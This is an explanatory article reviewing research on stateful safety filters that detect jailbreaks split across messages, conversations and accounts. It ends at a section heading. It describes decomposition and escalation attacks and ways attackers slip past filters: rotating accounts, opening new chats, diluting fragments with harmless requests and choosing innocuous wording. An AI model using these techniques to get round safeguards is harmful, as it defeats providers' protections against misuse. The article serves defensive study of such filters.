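# How filters with a memory detect jailbreak attacks split across messages

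## How a harmful request is divided and why a filter needs a history

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a large language model to produce material its provider prohibits. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many also add a safety filter. This is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that scores each message and blocks or flags it if the score is too high. A stateless filter judges each message on its own. A stateful filter stores earlier messages, or a compressed record of them, and takes them into account when it judges a new one. Most language model services use stateless defences, according to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

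That is a reasonable arrangement against people who ask outright for something prohibited. It does much less against people who never do.

### The job applicant

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a case of this kind. The company banned dozens of ChatGPT accounts whose operators seemed to be applying for remote jobs under invented identities, in a pattern that resembled a scheme with possible links to North Korea. OpenAI could not establish who or where the operators were. The operators asked for résumés and cover letters tailored to particular job advertisements, invented referees to vouch for the candidate, and answers to interview questions. Once they appeared to have been hired, they asked for help with code and messages to colleagues. A few months later, OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) reported more accounts doing much the same.

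*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the February case to illustrate its benchmark. The harmful goal is to get a remote job under a false identity, but the individual requests are for a cover letter or an interview answer. A model has no reason to refuse either, since honest people routinely ask for the same things.

The operators also asked for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls or logged in from the wrong country, and a good stateless filter might well catch those requests. But the fraud hardly depends on them, because the operators would still have a tailored résumé, a set of references and a plausible interview. The problem extends beyond job fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code,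 that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

### Why one message is not enough

Suppose a fraudster and an honest job-seeker both send the message *m*, a request for a cover letter for a database administrator job. A stateless filter computes its decision from *m* alone, as some function *f*(*m*). The same input gives the same output whether *f* is a list of forbidden words or the most capable language model, so the filter blocks both people or neither.

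Blocking at random doesn't help a filter that sees only the current message. If the filter blocks *m* with probability *p*, it stops a share *p* of both the fraudsters and the honest applicants. With one fraudster among 1,000 senders of *m*, setting *p* to 0.5 gives an even chance of stopping the fraudster's request and refuses about 500 honest applicants. Sun and colleagues call the honest request in such a pair a matched control, meaning that it asks for the same thing as the attacker's request, but nobody combines the answer with others to do harm. They point out that better classification of the current message cannot separate the two.

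Brown and colleagues go further and write of the "impossibility" of detecting misuse from individual prompts. Taken literally, that is too strong, because fraudsters and real applicants rarely send identical text, and small differences in wording give a stateless filter a little evidence. The argument is conclusive only where the messages are identical or where the attacker can choose wording that honest people also use, which isn't hard to do with a cover letter.

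A stateful filter computes *F*(*m*, *H*) instead, where *H* is the stored history. The same message can then pass when *H* contains one person's résumé and a question about notice periods, but fail when *H* contains six résumés under six names, followed by a batch of invented referees. The filter can distinguish these cases only if the two histories differ and it has access to the right one.

### Decomposition and escalation

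In a decomposition attack, an attacker divides a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, called fragments, and then combines the answers. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack by two conditions: a stateless judge passes every fragment, and the answers together contain enough to carry out the goal. The fragments have no fixed order.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example of the same structure. Someone building a robot might ask one question about battery chemistry, another about motor torque and a third about calibrating sensors. The answers all belong to one project, although no question paraphrases another and no single answer describes a robot.

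An escalation attack instead moves one conversation step by step from harmless to prohibited content, with each step relying on what the model has already said. Researchers' standard example is Crescendo, which *TwinGate* treats as a forerunner of decomposition. An escalation attack ends with a reply that contains prohibited content. A filter that reads replies might catch it even without memory, though the earlier turns make it much easier to see where the conversation is heading. A decomposition attack need never produce such a reply, because the attacker can assemble the prohibited result on their own computer after receiving the service's replies.

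A second practical difference is that escalation has to stay inside one conversation, because it uses the model's own earlier replies to push for more, while fragments can be spread across several. The fraudster can ask for the cover letter on Monday and the interview answers on Thursday, in a new chat or from a new account.

### Three ranges of memory

How far back and how widely a filter's history reaches therefore decides which attacks it can catch at all.

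The shortest range a filter's memory can cover is one conversation. The filter doesn't need to know anything about the sender, because the messages arrive together. This range is enough to detect escalation, but it fails against fragments once the user opens a new chat, which people also do for innocent reasons.

A filter can instead keep the history of one account. This requires a stable identifier that links a person's separate conversations, which Brown and colleagues assume for their defence. They concede that a determined attacker can rotate between accounts, but argue that each new account may need a new payment method or identity check, and that switching between accounts can itself look odd to the platform. In the job fraud, OpenAI did find and ban the accounts, but there were dozens of them. If one account wrote the résumés while another answered the interview questions, each account's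 history held only part of the fraud. Brown and colleagues say that the defender in this case had to reason across many users' sequences of requests.

At the widest range, the filter compares a new message with stored messages from all users, so it does not need to know who sent them. *TwinGate* assumes that the service receives only anonymous text. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a less strict design. It clusters earlier conversations across user accounts and passes the rare suspicious cluster to a second monitor, which judges whether the accounts are working together.

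A similarity threshold that works for one account can be useless for a whole service, because a filter makes more accidental matches as it stores more messages. Suppose two unrelated messages match by accident once in a million pairs. A filter that holds 100 messages from one account will make an accidental match for about one new message in 10,000. A filter that holds ten million messages from the whole service will make about ten for every new message.

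A filter with a wider memory also stores more of what people write. Liao and colleagues say a provider would have to settle issues including consent, retention periods, access control and auditing before searching users' histories across sessions. They present their method as an aid to monitoring and triage, not as a finished defence.

A filter needs to group the requests whose answers end up in the same hands, but none of the three ranges quite matches that group. In the paper on unlinkable identities, Sun and colleagues distinguish these requests from the ones a service can link through accounts, timing or network routes. One attacker with five accounts may look like five people, and the attack can pass if the filter splits it over several histories. Two colleagues behind one office connection may look like one person, and when a filter merges different people into one history, their innocent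 requests can together look sinister.

### Measuring likeness and measuring mistakes

To search a large history quickly, a filter needs a number for how alike two messages are. An encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the text. The usual way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

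Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose an encoder gives the fraudster's request for a cover letter the embedding (4, 3), an honest stranger's request for a cover letter (3, 4), and the fraudster's interview question about databases (−3, 4). All three have length 5. The two cover letter requests have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, while the fraudster's two requests have a similarity of (−12 + 12)/25 = 0.

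The filter then needs a threshold, the score at which it acts. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter would link the fraudster to the stranger but would not link the fraudster's own requests to each other. Some designs block a message when its similarity to a stored message passes the threshold. Liao and colleagues use the score only to fetch the *K* most similar stored messages. A language model then reads the whole bundle and makes the decision.

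Recall, one of the two main rates researchers use to grade filters, is the share of attacks that the filter catches, and it depends on what counts as one attack. If ten fraud schemes have five messages each, and a filter flags eight of the fifty messages, spread over seven schemes, its recall is 16% per message and 70% per harmful goal. *TwinGate* counts by goal and scores a goal as caught if the filter stops at least one of its fragments. This makes sense when the attacker needs every fragment, but it is lenient when the attacker can do without the missing one or has already collected four answers out of five.

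The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags, and its meaning depends on whether those items are requests or users. *TwinGate* gives 0.2% of harmless requests as an example of a tolerable ceiling. At that rate, a person who sends 200 harmless requests has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰), assuming the errors are independent. Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when the filter misses nothing. If a service handles a million harmless requests and 100 fragments, and the filter catches every fragment with the same false-positive rate, it raises 2,100 alarms, of which fewer than one in twenty is correct.

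Both rates fall as the threshold rises, so a single pair of figures is a poor measure of how good the underlying score is. Researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. But a filter with a respectable AUC can still be impractical. In this example, a threshold strict enough to spare all three harmless items would have to be above 0.7, and would catch only one of the two attacks.

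### An idea from image recognition

Stateful detection began with image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. These programs can be fooled by adversarial examples, pictures altered very slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. An attacker who can't see how the classifier works internally has to find the right alteration by trial and error, sending one nearly identical picture after another.

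Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used this habit to detect attacks. Their detector stores each user's recent queries as embeddings. For each new picture, it computes the average distance to the 50 nearest stored embeddings and flags the picture if that average is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures would be flagged. They trained the encoder that produces the embeddings by contrastive learning, which moved the embeddings of a picture and its rotated, brightened or otherwise altered copies closer together and those of different pictures farther apart.

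Two standard attacks still succeeded every time against the detector. The first took about 14,700 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, and the second took about 325,000 queries and set off 6,377. Both rates are about one alarm for every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum the design allows if each alarm empties the store and it has to refill to 50. If the attacker loses an account with every alarm, a single doctored picture becomes expensive because it uses up hundreds or thousands of accounts.

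In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers have plenty of accounts, so they compared each new picture with every stored picture, regardless of who sent it. They detected most of the attacks they tried after two to six queries. The method relies on their stated premise that attackers must send very similar pictures and harmless users rarely do. Attackers must do so because the final picture has to stay within a small distance of the original.

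The premise has exceptions even for pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that a series of stills from a security camera may set off such a detector. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) showed that the balance between catching attacks and flagging harmless queries depends on the encoder and the threshold, which designers had mostly picked by hand.

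Both halves of the premise fail for text. The fragments of one plan need not resemble each other, and the cover letter, the referee's praise and the answer about databases differ in subject and wording. Harmless messages often do resemble each other, because thousands of honest people want cover letters. The old method also needs too many messages. A detector that requires 50 stored neighbours before it fires can never fire on a plan with five fragments, the number Liao and colleagues used for each goal in their attack experiments.

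*TwinGate* describes the embedding similarity between fragments of the same request as "negligible", which somewhat understates the similarity. Liao and colleagues tested MiniLM, a small general-purpose encoder, on a bank of fragments from many different goals, both harmful and harmless. Given one fragment, MiniLM placed 69% of the others from the same goal among the ten nearest. After another model reworded the fragments, the figure fell to 53%. Embedding similarity therefore gives some evidence of a shared goal, but much of that evidence depends on wording, which the attacker chooses.

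## Experiments with whole conversations

The messages of a single conversation arrive together, but a filter still has to combine them into one verdict. Researchers have tried three main ways to do this.

### Joining, combining or attending

The simplest method is to join all the turns into one long text and give it to a classifier. This keeps every word, but the amount of computation grows quickly with the length of the conversation. Most language models use attention, which computes, for each token (a word or piece of a word), how much every other token matters to it, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of token pairs. A conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens each has about 38 million pairs in every layer of the model, and a simple filter repeats the work whenever a new message arrives. In *Defensive M2S* (2026), training on the full text of 779 conversations, with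 an average of 10.6 user turns, took 93 times as many tokens as training on a compressed version.

Harmless text can also make the harmful part harder to detect. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 safety filters on harmful passages surrounded by growing amounts of Wikipedia text. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, average recall per text fell by 50 percentage points. When the added text consisted of copies of the harmful passage instead, recall fell by only 18 points, so dilution lowered recall more than length did. Scoring the text in chunks recovered some of the loss, but this works only if at least one chunk looks harmful on its own. An escalation attack may well contain such a chunk near its end. The job fraudster's cover letter and interview answers contain none, so scoring them in separate chunks would lose the benefit of joining them.

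Scoring each turn once and combining the scores takes less computation. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, gives an argument against combining them by averaging. If every turn scores 0.5, any weighted average is also 0.5, however many turns there are, so an attacker can continue indefinitely without reaching a threshold of 0.7. Corll's formula instead takes the highest score of any turn and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that look at all suspicious, plus bonuses for signs such as steadily rising scores. Four turns at 0.5 then score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, while one turn at 0.3 among three clean ones scores 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.41.

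The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones. This result is less impressive because Corll built nearly all the attacks from phrases in known attack prompts, and the turn scores came from searching for such phrases. The formula caught nothing in two other collections, whose attacks used innocuous language, and no method of combining scores can help if every turn scores zero.

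In the third design, an encoder turns each message into an embedding and a second model looks for patterns across the embeddings. The filter can store the embeddings, so it needn't process old messages again. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, used a recurrent network as the second model. It keeps a fixed-length list of numbers as its memory and updates the list after every turn. The authors, who work for the security vendor Highflame, tested it on 210 attack conversations and 800 harmless ones. It caught 83% of the attacks, and 86% of its alarms were correct. This second figure is called precision, and researchers often combine it with recall into an F1 score:

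F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

DeepContext's F1 was 0.84. The same paper tested four language models with the full conversation and with only its last five turns. None did better with the full conversation, which lowered the F1 of Llama Guard 4, a safety filter from Meta, from 0.51 to 0.42. That fits the dilution result, though the paper doesn't separate dilution from other effects of length.

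### A detector that attends across turns

A fixed-length memory can lose a detail from an early turn before that detail matters. The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, June 2026) instead lets the second model look back at all the turns it keeps. All the authors work for Zscaler, another security vendor.

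The detector keeps the 24 most recent turns, cuts each to 256 tokens and marks who wrote it. An encoder with 278 million parameters processes each turn separately. It produces one embedding (a list of 768 numbers) for the whole turn and one for each token. The encoder compares tokens only within a turn, so a full-length conversation requires about 1.6 million comparisons per layer instead of 38 million.

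A smaller model then processes the turn embeddings in order. It adds information about each turn's position and speaker, and puts an extra slot at the front for evidence about the whole conversation. In each of its four layers, self-attention compares the turns with each other, so that a question in turn 9 can count for more because of a refusal in turn 3. Each layer also uses cross-attention to the token embeddings, so that a revealing phrase can still affect the result even if its turn's embedding has lost it. After the last layer, the model adds a weighted mixture of the turns to the extra slot and converts the result into a probability that the conversation is an attack. The filter flags the conversation if this probability is at least 0.5.

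Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks. They first trained only the second model, then both models together. The harmless half included conversations they had generated to resemble attacks in structure, such as long exchanges with gradually harder questions. The test set had 14,038 conversations, including 5,856 attacks.

| System | Recall per conversation | False-positive rate per conversation |
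|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Self-attention only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Cross-attention only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Average of the turn embeddings | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The full detector's F1 was 0.9394. Hu and colleagues report 0.8691 for the strongest competitor in the test, Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.7, which is 0.07 lower. But Opus's recall of 78.3% and precision of 90.6% give an F1 of 0.84. The published figure matches the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising attacks and one for recognising harmless conversations, whereas the detector's 0.9394 is for attacks alone. When both are scored on attacks alone, the detector leads by about 0.10, so the error understates its lead.

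However, the detector's lead may not carry over to other conversations. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that overlapped with the training set, but most of the harmless ones in both sets came from the same four collections, and the attacks used many of the same strategies. They also generated 3,211 of the 5,856 test attacks themselves. The detector was trained on nearly 100,000 examples roughly similar to the test conversations, while Opus had no such training. The comparison is fair for two products that a customer could install, but it is weaker evidence that attending across turns detects attacks better than giving the whole conversation to a capable model.

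The test also did not show whether joining the turns works worse. The paper's "concatenation" baseline is a Llama model that received only the last four turns. The natural comparison would be a model trained on the same 98,626 conversations in joined form, but nobody trained one.

The ablations, versions of the detector with a part removed, are more informative because they all had the same training data. Replacing the second model with a plain average of the turn embeddings lowered recall by 16.5 points. Self-attention alone restored most of the lost recall but raised nearly twice as many false alarms as the full detector, often on ordinary instructional conversations. Adding cross-attention brought the false alarms back down. Adding layers made little difference to recall, which was 90.3% with one layer, 89.8% with three and 92.1% with four.

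Hu and colleagues conclude that the detector's performance comes more from attention across turns than from the encoding of individual turns. But averaging the turns, which ignores their order, still gives an AUC of 0.960, against 0.987 for the full detector. Much of the evidence in these attacks must therefore be visible without knowing the order of the turns.

The paper also reports that the detector puts far more weight on late user turns in attacks than in harmless conversations, up to 16 times as much at turn 21. The paper describes this as an escalation detector that the model learned by itself. The model could equally have learned that the harmful turn tends to come late, since several of the paper's generated attack types place it there by design.

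The result gives little evidence of how well the detector catches decomposition attacks. Only 94 of the test attacks (1.6%) came from the collection of harmful requests split into parts, and the paper gives no separate recall for them. A detector could miss all 94 and still reach 92% overall recall if it caught slightly more of the other attacks.

### Prototypes and accumulated history

In November 2026, Qiu and Li published a simpler detector called JDPI in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*. JDPI has no second model. It joins the user's messages, turns them into a single embedding and checks whether the embedding is closer to known harmful examples or to known harmless ones.

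An off-the-shelf encoder isn't good enough for this, because it places texts by subject more than by harm. Qiu and Li therefore retrained one by contrastive learning. They took pairs of texts and labelled a pair as matching if both were harmful or both harmless, and as non-matching otherwise. Training minimises

log(1 + Σ exp[λ(*s*ₙ − *s*ₚ)])

where *s*ₚ is the cosine similarity of a matching pair, *s*ₙ that of a non-matching pair, and the sum covers all combinations of the two in a batch. The constant λ sets how strongly differences count. The loss is large when a harmful text lies closer to a harmless one than two texts of the same kind lie to each other. On the conversation data, a second phase of up to five rounds also divided the harmful texts into clusters and pushed the clusters apart.

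Qiu and Li found the prototypes by applying K-means, a standard clustering method, separately to the harmful and the harmless examples. K-means places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing, and the final centres are the prototypes. Each class had between four and twelve prototypes, which allows for several quite different kinds of harmful text.

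To score a new text, JDPI finds its distance *d*ₕ to the nearest harmful prototype and its distance *d*ᵦ to the nearest harmless one, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. The score is

*p* = exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) / [exp(−*d*ₕ/*T*) + exp(−*d*ᵦ/*T*)]

If the two distances are equal, *p* is 0.5. If *d*ₕ is 0.2 and *d*ᵦ is 0.5, *p* is 0.57 with *T* = 1 and 0.95 with *T* = 0.1, so a smaller *T* moves *p* further from 0.5. Qiu and Li chose *T* and the threshold using a separate set of examples.

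JDPI repeats this at every user turn and counts the conversation as blocked if any turn's score reaches the threshold. Qiu and Li tested two versions on 896 recorded conversations, one scoring only the current message and the other scoring all the user's messages so far. Including the earlier messages reduced false positives from 168 to 72 of the 328 benign conversations (51.22% to 21.95%) and missed attacks from 36 to 24 of 568 (6.34% to 4.23%).

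This is the most direct evidence in this group of experiments that memory helps, because only the history changed while the encoder, prototypes and threshold stayed the same. It also shows that memory can reduce false alarms as well as misses. Qiu and Li saved the encoder after the first training phase and after each of the five later rounds. History raised accuracy by 9 to 13 points in all five later versions, but misses rose in two of them. The version from the first phase flagged every conversation, with or without history.

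Part of the improvement may have come from the threshold, though, which Qiu and Li had set on complete prompts, each containing a whole request. A single message from the middle of a conversation looks quite different from a complete prompt, while the accumulated messages look increasingly like one as the conversation goes on. A threshold chosen for single messages might have given the memoryless version a much lower false-positive rate. The switch from complete prompts to conversations clearly affected an ordinary classifier that they trained on the same embeddings. It wrongly flagged 10.7% of harmless complete prompts but every harmless conversation in the replay, with or without history.

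With history, all 72 of JDPI's remaining false alarms came from the 160 conversations that contained harmful or toxic words but had a harmless goal, a false-positive rate of 45% for that group. JDPI flagged none of the 168 conversations that were harmless in every respect. Accumulating the text evidently reduced false alarms much more for plainly innocent conversations than for those in which people discussed an alarming subject for a good reason.

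The attacks were also all of one kind, which disguises words and spreads the instructions across turns. A single turn of such an attack is hard to interpret, so the conversation history is probably unusually useful.

### Single-prompt signals in dialogue

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, September 2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about conversation history. It started from GradSafe, an earlier method for checking single prompts. GradSafe pairs the prompt with the start of a compliant reply and computes the protected model's gradient, a list of numbers showing how changes to the model's parameters would make that reply more or less likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a new prompt by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the average gradient of known harmful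 prompts.

To apply this to dialogue, Sheta and colleagues moved a window over the user's messages, scored the joined text in each window and kept the highest score. With a window of one message, this is a stateless filter that flags a conversation based on its highest-scoring message. They also scored the full history as one text. The attacks were 537 human-written conversations, and the protected model was Llama 3.1 8B.

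With a window of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic and covered topics such as cooking and travel. It fell to 0.76 when they were 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The threshold transferred even worse, as the one that suited the synthetic set flagged 8.7% of the harmless conversations there and 90.9% of the real ones. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), which proposes a framework called Conversational Risk Accumulation, reports a similar fall for the filter Llama Guard 3, from an AUC of about 1 on synthetic conversations to 0.695 on human-written ones. The WildChat figures somewhat understate performance, because Sheta and colleagues found some jailbreak attempts among the supposedly harmless chats and left them in, but these are unlikely to explain a false-positive rate of 90.9%.

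Against the real conversations, more history made the detector worse. The AUC was 0.81 for single messages, 0.76 for windows of three and 0.74 for the full history. At a false-positive rate of 10% per conversation, the three versions caught 51%, 40% and 32% of the attacks. The decline was steepest in conversations with at least seven user messages, where one might expect history to be most valuable. In these, the AUC was 0.86 for single messages and 0.74 for the full history.

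Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which the harmless messages in a window pull its gradient away from the harmful direction. That is plausible for Llama, but the order reversed when they repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 7B. The full history did best, with an AUC of 0.59, and single messages reached only 0.56. Both are so close to the 0.5 expected from guessing that the reversal matters less than the loss of almost all the signal.

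Detection was even less accurate on escalation attacks. The researchers had an automated attacker run Crescendo against Llama and kept the 149 conversations in which it succeeded. Single-message scoring had an AUC of 0.50 on these. Three-message windows had an AUC of 0.31, so with them the successful attacks usually scored lower than ordinary chats. Although the attacker hadn't tried to evade the detector, its messages were neutral and formal, and the prohibited material appeared in the model's replies, which the detector didn't read. Llama Guard 3 did even worse when it wasn't shown the replies either, though it was designed to read them too.

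Accumulated history helped JDPI but hurt the gradient detector on Llama. The experiments differ in too many ways to explain this with confidence, but where the evidence appears probably matters. If an attack spreads its meaning over several messages, joining them can reveal it. Many of the human-written attacks apparently contained at least one message that gave them away, and a filter detects these better by looking at that message alone. Hu and colleagues' detector has access to both kinds of evidence, which is a good reason to favor its design even if the size of its lead is uncertain.

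### What a replay leaves out

All the results so far come from replay, in which researchers record or write conversations in advance and feed them to a filter. This is a sensible way to compare filters, because each one is tested on the same text. But the attacker in a recorded conversation can't react to the filter. When the filter raises an alarm at turn 4, the recording continues with turn 5, whereas a live attacker would reword the request, slow down, or give up and open a new conversation.

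Recorded attacks also become outdated. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that test conversations written in advance rarely succeed and that newer models soon resist nearly all of them. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) took 62 sequences of messages with which an automated attacker had beaten one of three language models, and replayed each sequence three times against all three models. A sequence worked again in 67% of trials on the model it had beaten and in 12% of trials on the other two. A set of recorded attacks can therefore consist largely of attacks that would fail against the protected model even without a filter. A filter's recall on the whole set may differ a lot from its recall on the few attacks that still work.

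In the same study, an attacker that could review its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while one without that record won none, although both had 15 attempts per contest. The defenders were language models doing tasks such as handling support tickets, not conversation filters, so the rates don't carry over to filters. But each attempt began in a fresh session, as it would if an attacker opened a new chat. When Jain and colleagues let the defender remember the earlier attempts too, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%, in a small test of 54 contests per condition.

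*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reported a similar result for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. Fixed attacks made defences look more robust than they were. Live tests of conversation filters are still unusual, but in *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) used a live automated attacker to test a filter that halts the conversation when a running score reaches a threshold.

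A persistent attacker can still get past a filter that does very well in replay tests. Hu and colleagues' detector missed 7.9% of attacks. Suppose an attacker starts ten conversations, each of which would succeed without the filter, and the misses are independent. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.921¹⁰, or about 56%. That chance could be higher if the attacker learns from each block, or lower if they repeat the same mistake. On average, the ten conversations would also set off about nine alarms, which should be more than enough to identify the attacker. But a filter can't add up those alarms if its history is cleared at the start of each conversation.

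## Experiments with all the requests of one account

A filter that tracks an account instead of a conversation keeps its history when the user opens a new chat, so fragments and alarms can accumulate across chats. Brown and colleagues, who gave the job fraud example, also built the main test of this idea, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). It measures how much an attacker gains by splitting a question and how easily a defender can detect the attempt.

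### Choosing the questions

Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker already has a weak model that refuses nothing, and wants help from a strong model whose safeguards would block the full question. To measure that help, they need questions on which the strong model makes a difference.

GPT-4.1 wrote 7,500 candidate biology questions in three rounds, starting from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous knowledge. Brown and colleagues kept a candidate only if strong models without safety training agreed on its answer (a check that it was answerable in principle), guarded frontier models consistently refused it, and the weak model, Qwen2.5 7B, did no better than guessing. They then removed the seven most similar of the 57 remaining questions, which left 50, or 0.7% of the candidates. Another set has 15 questions on cybersecurity. The code is public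 under the title *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, but researchers have to apply for access to the questions.

The filters matter because many jailbreak tests use questions whose answers are easy to find on the web, so a model that answers them breaks its rules but gives the attacker little. If the weak model already knows the answer, the attacker needs no help, and if the strong model answers the full question, there is no reason to divide it. Brown and colleagues checked this second case on the original WMDP questions, which strong models do answer, and found that dividing a question gave worse results than asking it directly. The gains on BSD therefore come from answers that the safeguards would otherwise have blocked, not from a general benefit of working in smaller steps.

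The size of those gains depends on the attacker's own model. With Llama 3.1 405B, help from GPT-5 raised accuracy from 34% to 71%. With Qwen3 235B, accuracy stayed at 73% with help from GPT-5 but rose to 85% with help from Gemini 2.5. Some of Llama's gain is misleading, because its starting score was low partly because it refused requests, and an attacker might be able to remove those refusals.

### Judging single fragments

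Brown and colleagues first tested filters without memory. They labelled fragments of BSD questions as harmful and fragments of WMDP questions as harmless, then measured how well Llama Guard 3 could tell them apart. Its AUC per message was 0.60 on fragments and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks that PAIR, an automated method, produced from the same kinds of question.

They then gave the defender an unusual advantage by training Llama Guard on 20% of the data, including examples of exactly the attacks it would face. The AUC rose to 0.89 for jailbreaks but only to 0.76 for fragments. Consistent with this result, in the internal activations of another model, Llama 3 8B, jailbreaks lay closer to the questions that models refuse, while fragments lay among the ones they answer.

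This test is hard because the harmless messages are pieces of questions about hazardous biology, so the filter can't succeed just by recognising the subject. That makes the test useful for studying topical overlap. But few real accounts send only such questions, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often the filter would flag ordinary customers.

### The latest requests or the most suspicious

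The simplest account-level memory is a rolling window, which keeps the last *k* requests and gives them to a classifier together. Brown and colleagues assumed the classifier could read at most about 30 requests of 1,000 tokens each. The window worked well when half of an account's requests were harmful. It failed when enough harmless requests came between the harmful ones to push the earlier fragments out of the window.

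Their alternative is a buffer of the most suspicious requests. It works in three steps:

1. The trained Llama Guard scores each new request on its own.
2. The buffer keeps the requests with the highest scores so far, up to 30 of them, however old they are.
3. A classifier rereads the whole buffer, from most to least suspicious, and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the service denies all further requests from the account.

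The job fraud shows the difference. Suppose each memory has room for three requests, and the account has sent these eight:

| Request, in order | Score | Rolling window | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé for "Anna" | 0.35 | | kept |
| Pasta recipe | 0.05 | | |
| Reference from an invented manager | 0.60 | | kept |
| Résumé for "Boris" | 0.45 | | kept |
| Interview answer about databases | 0.15 | | |
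| Spreadsheet formula | 0.10 | kept | |
| Birthday poem | 0.05 | kept | |
| Cover letter | 0.20 | kept | |

The window now contains nothing suspicious, but the buffer contains two names and an invented referee, which a capable reader might well question. Suppose the ninth request is about poisons in a crime novel. It has nothing to do with the fraud, but it looks worse on its own and scores 0.50, so it replaces the request naming Anna in the buffer. The buffer then no longer contains the evidence that one account is applying for jobs under two names.

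### What the buffer gained

Brown and colleagues tested the buffer on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier requests. Harmless users made only harmless requests, while each request from a harmful user had a fixed chance of being harmful. The buffer could hold all the requests of an account with 30 or fewer, but it had to leave out at least 370 from an account with 400.

The trained Llama Guard's AUC rose from 0.76 per message to 0.79 per user, while that of Llama 3 70B, a general model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The general model was worse at judging single messages but much better at judging a collection, which suggests that finding a pattern across requests takes a different ability from recognising a bad request. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the stronger model's better use of the examples it is given.

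These comparisons change both the filter's memory and the unit it classifies, from a message to an account. An account provides more evidence than a message, even to a simple filter. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless messages form two bell curves of equal width, with independent errors. An AUC of 0.76 then means that harmful messages score one standard deviation higher on average. If 20 of an account's 100 requests are harmful, a plain average of the scores gives an AUC of about 0.92 per account. If only one is harmful, the average gives 0.53, which is barely better than guessing. Using a plain average as a baseline would have helped show how much the buffer's selection added.

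Rare fragments remained a problem for the buffer too. Brown and colleagues report that, with every classifier they tried, an attacker can still cause many more false alarms by mixing in enough harmless requests. At the threshold that caught 90% of harmful users, the buffer's precision was 18.7% when one request in ten was harmful and 13.0% when one in a hundred was. More than four in five alarms were therefore false, and each false alarm would have locked out an honest user.

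The buffer's precision of 17.4% with one harmful request in 4,000 is probably not a success, although the paper presents it as steady even at extreme dilution. At that rate, a supposedly harmful user with 400 requests has a 90% chance of having sent no harmful request. No filter can distinguish users who sent none from harmless users, so a filter can catch 90% of the supposedly harmful users only by flagging nearly everybody. Its precision is then roughly the share of supposedly harmful users in the test, however good the filter is. The buffer did only slightly better than this with one harmful request in ten, which suggests that catching 90% of harmful users was too demanding a target throughout.

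In the same results, every figure in the column labelled as the false-positive rate equals 1 minus the precision, so the column gives the share of alarms that were false, not the share of harmless users who would be flagged. A provider would need that second share before deciding whether to block accounts automatically.

### A buffer filled by a weak scorer

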